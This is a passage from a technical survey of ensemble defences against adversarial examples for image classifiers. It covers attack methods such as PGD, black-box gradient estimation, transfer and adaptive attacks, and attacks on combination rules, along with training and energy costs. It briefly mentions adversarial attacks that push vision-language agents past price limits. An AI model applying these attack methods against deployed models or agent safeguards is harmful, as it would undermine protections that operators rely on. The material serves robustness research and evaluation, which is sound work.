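# Ensemble defences: what they cost, why their members fail together, and how the combination rule is attacked

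## How an ensemble defence works and what its attacker can do

An ensemble defence runs several machine-learning models on the same input and combines their outputs, in order to resist inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. The models are the members of the ensemble, and the procedure that turns their outputs into one answer is its combination rule. Statisticians have long combined models to raise accuracy, because separate models make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel when the outputs are averaged. Defence is a harder use of the technique because an attacker deliberately searches for an input on which the combined answer is wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list, and the definitions here follow that case.

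### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network assign it to a wrong class of their choosing. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of 0.06 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the change evidently matters much more than its size.

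*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple reason. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n pixel values by a weight and adding the results. If every pixel value changes by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 pixel values, so changes far too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score. Neural networks are not linear, but on this account they are close enough for the same effect to occur.

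An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, in a way that makes a model give a wrong answer. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Researchers most often require that no pixel value change by more than ε, or ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image and x′ is the changed one. With a budget of 8/255, a pixel value stored as a whole number from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8.

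The standard way to find such an input is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss L(f(x), y), a number that grows as the output of model f on image x departs from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss. PGD begins at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) ]

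Each step moves every pixel by α in the harmful direction. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step of size ε, which takes less computation but is a weaker attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence for the networks they examined, but it does not automatically carry over to a defence with an awkward combination rule.

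Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, scored 87.3% on unaltered images. At a budget of 8/255, it scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure because a stronger attack may find errors that the tested one missed.

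That network owed its resistance to adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as two nested problems, where θ stands for the model's weights, E for the average over the training data, and δ for any change within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary learning on the images the attack finds. In practice the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, updates the weights on the resulting images, and repeats. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where the same architecture reaches 95.2% with ordinary training. As Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) point out in *MORA*, ensembles appeal largely because their designers hope to gain robustness without this loss of accuracy.

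### Six ways to combine members

An ensemble has M members. Member m receives the image x and returns one raw score per class, its logits zₘ(x). The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities pₘ(x) by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The entries for class k are zₘ(x)ₖ and pₘ(x)ₖ. Yu and colleagues test the first three combination rules in the table below. The other three either pick one member or weight the members according to the input.

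The right-hand column gives an invented example in which three members classify a picture of a cat as either cat or dog. In two of them, the cat logit is 1 higher than the dog logit, which gives cat a probability of 0.73. An attacker has made the third member's dog logit 5 higher than its cat logit, which gives cat a probability of 0.007.

| Combination rule | Answer on input x | The cat picture |
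|---|---|---|
| Averaging logits | the class k with the largest (1/M) Σₘ zₘ(x)ₖ | dog (the average cat lead is −1) |
| Averaging probabilities | the class k with the largest (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(x)ₖ | dog (cat averages 0.49) |
| Majority vote | the class k that is the top class of the most members | cat, by two votes to one |
| Random choice of one member | draw m with probability qₘ, then the class k with the largest pₘ(x)ₖ | cat two times in three, if all qₘ are equal |
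| Cascade | the top class of the first member whose largest probability reaches a threshold τ, or of member M if none does | cat at τ = 0.7, dog at τ = 0.9 |
| Input-dependent gate | the class k with the largest Σₘ gₘ(x) pₘ(x)ₖ, where the weights gₘ(x) are non-negative and sum to 1 | dog once the third member has more than about 32% of the weight |

The members are the same in all six rows, but the answer varies. A stricter threshold makes the cascade worse here, because the two correct members have low confidence and the fooled one has high confidence. In a gate, another network usually computes the weights gₘ(x) from the image. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, considered a gate as an alternative to plain averaging of probabilities and found that the two performed similarly.

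### The argument for the defence

The defender assumes that an ensemble's members make different errors. Different starting weights, training data or architectures put the boundaries between classes in different places, so a change that carries an image over one member's boundary may not carry it over another's. If an altered image has a 20% chance of fooling each of five members, independently, it fools a majority only 5.8% of the time. Correlated failures raise that figure. Voting also helps only if each member usually resists the attack. At 80% per member, the same calculation gives 94%, so the vote is fooled more often than any single member. Transfer attacks, which use an adversarial example computed for one model against another, exploit errors that members share. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

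The argument also depends on the claim that a single change must fool many members before the combined answer goes wrong. This is true by definition for a majority vote between two classes, but not for the other rules, as the cat picture shows. Attacks on the combination rule exploit this. They may produce one very confident error that outweighs several less confident correct answers, trigger an early exit from a cascade, or shift a gate's weight towards the weakest member. Yu and colleagues' attack fooled real ensemble defences that average logits, while most of the members still had the right answer.

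The remaining claim is that it is hard to find a change that fools many members at once. The intuition is that the members' gradients point in different directions, so a step that helps the attacker against one member is useless or counterproductive against another. An attacker can counter this with a joint attack, which treats the ensemble as one large model and runs PGD on its combined output.

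Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early test of the argument. They trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds, and attacked them using the one-step method with a budget of 0.25. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. A lone network of the same general type had an error rate of 89.4% in their experiments, so the eleven extra networks gave almost no protection. The test was harsh for the defence because no member had undergone adversarial training and nothing in the training encouraged the members to differ. Later designs try to fix these two weaknesses.

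All of this reasoning assumes that the operator can afford to run the members on every input, and attacks on running cost target that assumption.

### Who the attacker is

An attacker with full knowledge ("white-box" in the literature) has the combination rule and every member's architecture and weights, and can compute gradients through the entire system. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, make one exception: where a defence draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws. Choosing a member at random still protects less than one might expect, because the attacker can average over many draws. If all members are equally likely to be chosen, the average of their probabilities is the averaging rule in the table, and the attacker can run PGD against it.

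Other attackers can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, showed how to recover a usable gradient this way. The attacker adds n small random patterns δᵢ to the image, scaled by σ, records the score F of the desired class each time, and weights each pattern by the score it earned:

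∇F(x) ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ δᵢ F(x + σδᵢ)

PGD then uses the estimate in place of the true gradient. Against a single large image classifier, with a budget of 0.05, this forced a wrong class of the attackers' choosing on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that they quote for a commercial service of the time, the median attack would cost about $28. When the classifier returned only its top label, the attack still worked on 90% of images, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries. The procedure doesn't depend on how many members the ensemble has, but an ensemble that returns only the winner of a vote takes many more queries to attack than one that returns averaged probabilities.

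The third kind of attacker builds or downloads a substitute model, attacks it with full knowledge of it, and submits the resulting examples to the real target, hoping they transfer. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes substitutes built with only 800 queries to the target. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the resulting examples, respectively. Such high rates are not typical, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that between a few percent and almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the models and the data.

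The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the defender's training and the quality of the substitute. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under a direct seven-step attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy without adversarial training, which made the attack largely ineffective. *Guessing Smart* (2018) warns that transfer attacks can fail completely once a defender reduces transfer. Targets whose internals are not public are also harder to attack. *JECA^2* (2026), an attack on models that inspect images for forgery, reached only 11.9–18.2% success against closed general-purpose vision-language models, compared with 2.7% for random noise.

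### Why a static test says little

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, distinguish a static adversary, who uses existing attacks without regard to the defence, from an adaptive one, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. A static test shows only that the defence resists inputs optimised for some other objective, often fooling an undefended model. A search against the defended system itself might still succeed. Athalye and colleagues also note that the defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one working attack to refute the defence.

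He and colleagues tested the difference on feature squeezing, a defence that runs one classifier on an image, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs disagree too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against static attacks. He and colleagues included the squeezing step in their search for adversarial examples. Even with MNIST images reduced to one bit per pixel, the strongest setting, they found a working adversarial example for every image, although the average distortion rose from 1.38 to 3.86. The combined detector was not much stronger than its best single component. He and colleagues found similar results for two other combinations of defences and concluded that an ensemble of weak defences is not strong.

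Designers responded by testing against adaptive attacks of their own, but this was not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which came with such tests, and broke every one. Three were ensembles. For one of these, trained with an objective that rewards diversity among members, the designers had reported 48.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Their attack had stopped too early, and existing methods were enough to lower that figure. Tripling the step size of PGD brought it down to 26%, running 250 iterations to 10%, and using three restarts per image to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, reduced it to 0%.

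In other cases, the search fails because of gradient masking, which means the defence gives the attacker useless gradients even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences they studied relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

### Ensembles that attack, and ensembles that train

Attackers use ensembles too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, reasoned that a change which fools several substitutes at once has probably found something common to them, and will therefore transfer better to an unknown target. Their method minimises

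−log( Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′)

where Jᵢ(x′) is the probability that substitute i gives to the desired wrong class, the αᵢ are weights that sum to 1, and d measures the size of the change, with λ setting its importance. The sum is a weighted version of the rule that averages probabilities. In other words, the method is already a full-knowledge attack on an ensemble.

Liu and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that joint attacks are hard. They used five image classifiers whose gradients were nearly at right angles to one another. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, examples computed on four of the classifiers reduced those four to 0% accuracy and the fifth to at most 6%. However, the changes to the images were large. The typical pixel moved by about 17 on the 0–255 scale, while a budget of 8/255 would allow at most 8.

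Attackers now routinely use several substitute models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) lists current attacks on models that read both images and text, and each attack uses three to five substitutes. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack meant to get agents built on such models past price limits succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o about 13–16% of the time with one substitute and 41% with two. Adding two more raised the success rate only to 45%.

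Ensemble adversarial training has a confusingly similar name, but it is a method for training a single model. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, in which the model learns from adversarial examples computed on other, fixed models. A network that trains on one-step attacks against itself can reduce its loss by making those attacks weak, without becoming robust. Examples from a fixed outside model do not weaken as the network changes. The method produced strong resistance to transferred examples on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It needs the extra models only during training, and the trained network then makes predictions alone. Grefenstette and colleagues distinguish this method from their ensemble defence, in which several members jointly produce every prediction and the attacks used in training target them as a unit.

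## The cost of several models in computation, memory and energy

An ensemble of M members needs roughly M times the computation, memory and energy of one model, though some training methods need more, and some designs need only as much as a single network to produce an answer. An operator trains each version once, but running it uses computation and energy on every input, including the great majority that nobody has tampered with.

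*Ensemble-in-One* (Cai, Ning and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for more efficient ensembles, compares how memory, training time and inference (running a trained model to get an answer) grow with M. The table below gives a finer breakdown. K is the number of attack steps in adversarial training. Training is measured in forward-backward passes, each of which runs a batch of images through a network and then works back through its layers to obtain gradients.

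| Cost | One model | M members | M = 5, K = 10 | Effect of parallel hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, passes per batch | 1 | M | 5 | shorter wait |
| Adversarial training, passes per batch | K + 1 | M(K + 1) | 55 | shorter wait, but a joint attack makes the members exchange outputs at every step |
| Round-robin training, passes per batch | none | MK + M(M − 1) | 70 | shorter wait, but the members exchange training examples |
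| Stored parameters | P | MP | 5P | same total, spread over more devices |
| Computation per answer | 1 forward pass | M forward passes | 5 | none |
| Delay per answer | t | Mt, one after another | 5t | falls to the time of the slowest member |
| Energy per answer | E | about ME | about 5E | no saving |

### Training

Ordinary training takes one pass per batch. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes 11: ten to find the altered images and one to update the weights. If five members train jointly against attacks on their combined output, each attack step has to run all five, so the attack takes 50 passes and the weight updates take 5, for a total of 55. *DVERGE* (2020) uses this kind of joint training as a comparison for its own method, with ten attack steps of 2/255 and a maximum perturbation of 8/255. Attacking each member separately would also take 55 passes, 11 per member.

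Counting passes overstates the running time of adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) gives 2ND arithmetic operations for a forward pass and 4ND for a backward pass, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of data. About half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, which an attack does not need. An attack step should therefore take about two thirds of the computation of a full forward and backward pass, so ten attack steps and one training step should take about as much as 7.7 full passes, not 11. The 2023 conference version of *Ensemble-in-One* reports 0.5 hours for ordinary training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 20 layers, and 4.2 hours for ten-step adversarial training, which is 8.4 times as long.

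Other measurements vary more. In *Ignition Phase* (2025), one run through the training data with a larger network, ResNet-50, took 19.25 seconds with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with a twenty-step attack. That is 6.4 times as long, while the same reasoning predicts about 14 times. Perhaps the ordinary run spent much of its time on non-arithmetic work such as loading images. For RoBERTa, a language model, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) found that PGD training took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the dataset.

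These requirements are modest in absolute terms for small image classifiers. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), a single adversarial training run for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about 1 hour 22 minutes on one Nvidia GH200 processor. Five such runs would take nearly seven hours on one processor, or about 1 hour 22 minutes on five processors in parallel.

Training on an attack that needs less computation saves more than extra hardware can. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, train on a one-step attack that begins at a random point within the budget. This needs two passes per batch, so five members would need 10 passes, compared with 55 for the ten-step attack. Combined with standard tricks for fast training, the method took six minutes to produce a CIFAR-10 classifier with 45% robust accuracy against PGD at 8/255. However, it can fail through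 what Wong and Rice call catastrophic overfitting, in which the network abruptly loses its resistance to PGD partway through training but still resists the one-step attack.

Methods that make members differ add computation to training, and this can grow with the number of pairs of members. Three such methods recur in the literature. ADP rewards differences in members' predictions for the incorrect classes, GAL penalises members when their gradients point the same way, and DVERGE trains each member on examples that exploit the weaknesses of the others. In an ensemble of M members, GAL compares all M(M − 1)/2 pairs, but most of the computation goes into the gradients, which are computed once per member. Cai and colleagues therefore class its training computation as proportional to M. DVERGE needs M(M − 1) full passes because each member learns from examples made for every other member, so Cai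 and colleagues class its training computation as growing with M².

Training work eventually grows in proportion to M², but it grows more slowly in small ensembles. Cai and colleagues report training times of 13.5 hours for three members, 26.6 for five and 49.3 for eight (their introduction gives 11 hours for three). Growth in proportion to M² would have made eight members take 7.1 times as long as three, but the measured factor is 3.7. This is close to what the formula in the table predicts. With ten attack steps per member, it gives 36, 70 and 136 passes, so eight members should take 3.8 times as long as three. Most of the work at these sizes is finding the examples, and that work grows only in proportion to M. The exchange between members becomes the larger part when there are more than eleven members.

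### Memory, delay, testing and upkeep

ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters. At four bytes each, they occupy about 102 megabytes, so five members need 512 megabytes. Training takes more, because the common Adam optimiser stores the gradient and two running averages alongside each weight. One member then needs about 410 megabytes and five need about 2 gigabytes, before counting the intermediate values that each batch leaves in memory. A data-centre processor holds this easily, but a cheap camera may not. Memory runs short much sooner with language models. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, and five take 700 gigabytes.

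Delay is the only added burden that parallel hardware can almost remove. Five members running on five devices take as long as the slowest member, plus a negligible time to combine the outputs. The operator then has to own or rent five devices, and the total computation stays the same.

Extra members also increase the attacker's computation, since each PGD step against the combined output runs all M of them. This doesn't help the defender much, because the attacker runs the extra members only on the images under attack, while the defender runs them on every image that arrives.

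Testing an ensemble of M members properly also takes M times as much computation. An attack with 250 iterations and three restarts, like the one Tramèr and colleagues used, takes 750 passes per image against a single model and 3,750 against five members. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the five-member ensemble requires 37.5 million passes. A designer with limited hardware therefore has a reason to use fewer iterations or fewer images.

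An operator who adds a class or collects new training data needs to retrain all M members. Even replacing one member is awkward if the members were trained against each other's weaknesses, because the others learned to complement the old one.

### What extra members add

To motivate their design, Cai and colleagues collect results for ResNet-20 ensembles of three sizes on CIFAR-10. Each cell of the table shows accuracy on transferred examples at a budget of 0.03 before the slash, and accuracy under a full-knowledge attack at a much smaller budget of 0.01 after it.

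| Training method | 3 members | 5 members | 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, separate | 0.0% / 1.5% | 0.0% / 2.1% | 0.0% / 3.2% |
| ADP | 0.0% / 9.6% | 0.0% / 11.8% | 0.0% / 12.0% |
| GAL | 39.7% / 11.4% | 32.4% / 31.7% | 22.4% / 37.0% |
| DVERGE | 53.2% / 40.0% | 57.2% / 48.9% | 63.6% / 57.9% |

Adding members has almost no benefit with ordinary training and little with ADP. With GAL, it helps against the full-knowledge attack but lowers accuracy on transferred examples from 39.7% to 22.4%. This loss seems to arise during training, not when the outputs are combined. When Cai and colleagues tested one member of each GAL ensemble alone on transferred examples, accuracy also fell, from 34.3% for the member of the three-member ensemble to 20.6% for the member of the eight-member ensemble.

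In the same test, one member of DVERGE's eight-member ensemble gets 57.4% of the transferred examples right by itself, and all eight together get 63.6%. Running the full ensemble therefore takes eight times the computation per answer for a gain of about six percentage points. The other seven members help much more against the full-knowledge attack, where one member alone scores 27.8% and all eight score 57.9%, although these two figures come from different samples of test images.

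Later attacks showed that figures like these are too high. The diversity-trained ensemble that Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0% used ADP, and Yu and colleagues' attack on combined outputs also lowered the figures for GAL and DVERGE. Adding adversarial training doesn't close the gap between weak and strong tests. *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarially trained versions of all three at a budget of 0.031, first with twenty steps of PGD and then with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Robust accuracy dropped from 46.0% to 36.1% for ADP, from 42.6% to 34.7% for GAL and from 48.7% to 44.3% for DVERGE. Some of the apparent benefit of larger ensembles may therefore hold only against PGD with a fixed number of steps, and disappear against an attacker who spends longer.

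### Energy measurements

Energy use follows total computing time fairly closely. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) found that energy use grew in proportion to GPU hours for an image classifier and a weather model, and *Green MLOps to Green GenOps* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between running time and energy in both training and inference. Spreading the work over more processors therefore saves time but not energy. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025), moving language models from one GPU to two or four always shortened the run, never reduced energy use, and sometimes increased it.

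The factor M is only approximate for energy, because a busy processor does more work per joule than an underused one. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations on two generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They found that differences in utilisation alone could change energy use three- to fivefold, which at the upper end is as large as the effect of going from one member to five. An ensemble of small networks that efficiently shares a half-empty GPU might use well under M times the energy of one network, while a badly scheduled ensemble might use more than M times.

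Omar, Bogner and colleagues (2024), in *The More the Merrier?*, studied the energy use of ensembles directly, in a controlled experiment with older and much smaller kinds of model. They took four standard classifiers (a support vector machine, a decision tree, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours) and formed all eleven possible groups of two, three or four. They tested each ensemble on four datasets of tabular data, which ranged from 303 heart patients to 123,117 records of network traffic. The experiment compared majority voting with a meta-model, an extra classifier that learns how to combine the outputs. It also compared training every member on all the data with giving each member a separate share. This made 176 combinations. The team ran each one 30 times on a server CPU and used a software tool to estimate the combined energy of training and inference.

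| Ensemble size | Average energy | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 models | 478.4 J | 0.782 |
| 3 models | 765.4 J | 0.774 |
| 4 models | 1,047.7 J | 0.780 |

On average, energy use rose slightly faster than the number of models, and accuracy did not rise. Omar and colleagues recommend ensembles of two or at most three models. However, the effect on accuracy depended on the combination rule. From two models to four, the mean F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases, with 1 as the best value) rose from 0.808 to 0.828 with majority voting but fell from 0.756 to 0.732 with the meta-model. Voting also used about 34% less energy than the meta-model. Even with voting, the small gain in accuracy required more than twice the energy.

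How the data was divided and which classifiers were combined mattered as much as size. Giving each member its own share of the data cut energy use by 45.7% and lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. The support vector machine used so much energy that pairing it with naive Bayes took 667 joules under voting, compared with 136 for the three other classifiers together. Omar and colleagues warn that their results do not transfer easily to deep learning, and they did not test any of the ensembles against attacks.

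Measurements on neural networks are scarcer. In *Energy-Aware Ensemble Learning for Coffee Leaf Disease Classification*, Moreira, Moreira and Rodrigues (2026) trained three compact image classifiers and combined them in pairs. Training each network used about 0.16 kilowatt-hours. A complete evaluation of a pair, which included training five small meta-models, used between 0.007 and 0.014 kilowatt-hours. They conclude that an ensemble's operating energy is minimal, but they compare a full training run with a single evaluation on a dataset of 1,560 photographs. Between 11 and 25 such evaluations would use as much energy as training one of the networks, and a deployed system might process as many images as those evaluations cover in a day. They designed the system for cheap devices on farms but measured its energy use on a cloud server, where the CPU accounted for nearly nine tenths of the total.

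*Pagoda* (2025) studied single networks on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, an edge device (a small computer that runs a model where the data are produced). Choosing a better power setting than the default saved up to 15% of the energy with little loss of speed. That saving would not offset the energy used by even one extra ensemble member.

None of these studies measured an adversarially trained ensemble. The closest is *Towards Sustainable SecureML* (2024), which measured single models. It found that robust models used more energy than ordinary ones, and that training energy rose about tenfold as the perturbation budget increased. That rise is surprising, because a larger budget does not by itself require more attack steps, and it may depend on how the attack was set up. The energy used by an ensemble has to be estimated. If a GH200 draws an assumed average of 500 watts, the 82-minute training run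 for ResNet-18 uses about 0.7 kilowatt-hours, and training five members uses about 3.4. For classifiers of this size, inference is likely to use more energy than training once the system is in regular use.

### One network that holds many members

Cai and colleagues try to keep the benefit of training many members together without running them all. They replace each convolutional layer of ResNet-20 with two copies that have different weights, and a random gate picks one copy each time an image passes through. The copies picked across the layers form a path, and each path is a complete ResNet-20. With 19 such layers there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, paths, but the network stores only about twice the usual number of parameters. Only one path is active at a time, so the intermediate values take no more memory than those of a single model.

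The method uses DVERGE's round-robin training. At each step it samples three paths, finds examples that exploit each path's weaknesses, and trains the other two paths on those examples. The computation grows with the square of the number of sampled paths, not with the number of paths in the network. Training took 10.9 hours, compared with 49.3 for eight DVERGE members and 4.2 for one adversarially trained model.

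At the end, the designer extracts one random path, fine-tunes it briefly and deploys it alone, at the inference cost of a single ResNet-20. It scored 64.1% on transferred examples at a budget of 0.03, about the same as the eight-member DVERGE ensemble. Under full-knowledge attack at 0.01, it scored 51.9%, better than the five-member DVERGE ensemble but worse than the eight-member one. Such a path scored only 3.4% under full-knowledge attack at 0.03, so it mainly resists transferred attacks. When Cai and colleagues added adversarial training to both methods, theirs no longer had an advantage over DVERGE.

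Many members take part in training, but only one makes the prediction, so the others cannot outvote it when an attack succeeds. The operator can restore an ensemble by averaging three paths, each from a separately trained network of this kind, but this triples the computation for both training and inference. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, Cai and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on transferred examples from 51.7% to 54.3%.

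### Pruned copies of one model

Pruning a network means deleting the parameters that seem to matter least. Efficient Ensemble Defense, the method in *Two is Better than One* (Jung and Song, 2025), builds small ensemble members by pruning one adversarially trained base model. It ranks the parameters by four measures of importance and, for each measure, prunes three copies of the model using partly different training data. The twelve pruned models can form 4,083 teams of two or more. The method selects a small team whose members rarely fail together, then trains them jointly.

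The selection uses a diversity score. For a team of S members, let pᵢ be the probability that exactly i of them fail on an attacked image. (Jung and Song describe pᵢ as the failure probability of the i-th model, but the formula only makes sense with the reading given here.) Then

p_one = Σᵢ (i/S) pᵢ

p_two = Σᵢ [i(i − 1) / (S(S − 1))] pᵢ

RD = 1 − p_two / p_one

Here p_one is the chance that a randomly chosen member fails, and p_two is the chance that two randomly chosen members both fail. RD is the probability that a second member does not fail when the first has failed. Suppose three members each fail on 30% of images. RD is 0 if they always fail on the same images, 1 if no two fail on the same image, and 0.7 if they fail independently. Jung and Song also use 0.7 as their threshold. The score depends on how strong the members are as well, so independent members that each fail half the time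 would reach only 0.5.

A stopping rule saves further computation. The system runs the members one at a time and keeps a running average of their outputs, ŷₜ after t members. After each member it computes how much the average has just changed, uₜ = KL(ŷₜ ‖ ŷₜ₋₁), where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It also computes a confidence cₜ, the square of the largest class probability. These give a stopping probability

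qₜ = sigmoid(a·uₜ + b·cₜ)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the rule to behave as intended, a must be negative and b positive, so that the system stops when the answer is both stable and confident. The formal stopping point is the t with the largest value of qₜ(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ₋₁). Finding that maximum exactly would mean running every member, so the published algorithm checks a criterion after each one and stops as soon as the answer meets it. The saving thus depends on the input, which gives an attacker something to aim at.

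For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the whole team keeps 2.2 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million in the base model. It scored 86.1% on unaltered images and 48.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the base model scored 87.1% and 48.0%. It also ran 1.86 times faster than the base model, which is a single unpruned network. The speed-up over an ordinary ensemble of full-size members would be larger. Nearly all of the speed-up comes from pruning, since the team was already 1.80 times faster without the stopping rule. The rule matters more when the designer prunes less. With half of the parameters kept, it raised the speed-up from 1.27 to 1.64, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.4%, which is 4.4 percentage points above the base model's.

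Jung and Song acknowledge that their method takes a lot of computation to train. They train the base model for 100 epochs (runs through the training data), prune for 20, fine-tune the pruned copies for 40 and train the team for 80. If all twelve copies go through pruning and fine-tuning, those two stages alone take 720 epochs. Heavy pruning also lowers accuracy. When the team keeps only 5% of the parameters, it scores 74.4% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a team that keeps 10% runs 2.84 times faster than the unpruned ResNet-50. Its accuracy drops by about two points on unaltered images, under PGD and under AutoAttack, and by 3.5 to 4.6 points under two other attacks.

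### One member at random

The simplest saving is to store all the members but run only one, picked at random, on each input. This reduces the computation, delay and energy per answer to those of a single model, but the ensemble still needs the same storage, training and upkeep.

The operator loses the accuracy gained by averaging, because the expected accuracy is now the mean of the members' accuracies. In Cai and colleagues' results, three averaged paths classified 90.3% of unaltered images correctly, while one path classified 88.5% correctly. The answer for the same image can also change from one query to the next. When Cai and colleagues left the random gates on after training, overall accuracy fluctuated by one to two percentage points.

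### Whether shared parameters mean shared weaknesses

Sharing parameters between members saves memory but might undermine the reason for having several of them. If two members process an image with the same weights for most of their depth, a change to the image that corrupts the output of those shared layers should affect both.

The paths in Ensemble-in-One behave this way to some extent. Cai and colleagues made adversarial examples for one path and tested them on other paths. Fewer transferred than between ordinary, separately trained networks, but far more than between DVERGE members, which share no weights. They attribute the transfer to the shared weights and say this is why averaging several paths adds so little.

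An earlier experiment points the other way. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) builds an ensemble of 30 members in which each answers a different yes-or-no question about the image, and the pattern of answers identifies the class. With separate members, the ensemble had 8.2 million parameters and scored 51.1% under PGD at a budget of 0.04. With shared parameters, it had 0.49 million, fewer than two of the separate members, and scored 71.6%. The members had different tasks, which may have kept their weaknesses different even though they shared most of their weights. But the shared version was also more accurate on unaltered images, 85.1% against 79.2%, so it may just have learned better. The robustness figures may also be unreliable, because one of the ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues broke was a related design using error-correcting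 codes.

Pruned copies fall in between, since they start from the same trained weights and then diverge. Jung and Song tested how much the different training data contributed. When all the copies used the same data, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.7%, against 48.1% for the standard version. The standard version also had twelve candidates for its team rather than four, so the 2.4-point difference is not purely an effect of the data. Dividing the data further, so that each copy trained on less of it, lowered accuracy from 48.1% to 46.7%.

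## What it means for members to fail together

How much an ensemble defence helps depends on how often its members fail on the same inputs. The simplest case has no attacker, only ordinary inputs that some members get wrong.

### The arithmetic of independence

If five members each fail independently on 20% of inputs, a majority fails on about 5.8% of inputs, usually with exactly three failing (10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%). With nine such members the figure is 2.0%, and it approaches zero as the ensemble grows. If the five members always fail on the same inputs, a majority fails on 20%, the same rate as any one member alone.

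Partial overlap can be worse than complete overlap, because it can make the majority fail more often than any single member. Suppose that whenever any member fails, exactly three of the five do, and every group of three is equally likely. If each member fails on 20% of inputs, the majority fails on 33%.

The usual summary of overlap is correlation. For two members that each fail with probability p, the correlation between their failures is

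ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

This is 0 for independent failures and 1 for complete overlap. In an ensemble of N members with an average correlation of ρ, the share of members that fail varies from input to input, with variance

[p(1 − p) / N] · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first bracket is the variance for independent members. The second is the penalty for the covariance between each member and the N − 1 others. Since n independent members would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n, the ensemble has the same variance as

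n_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

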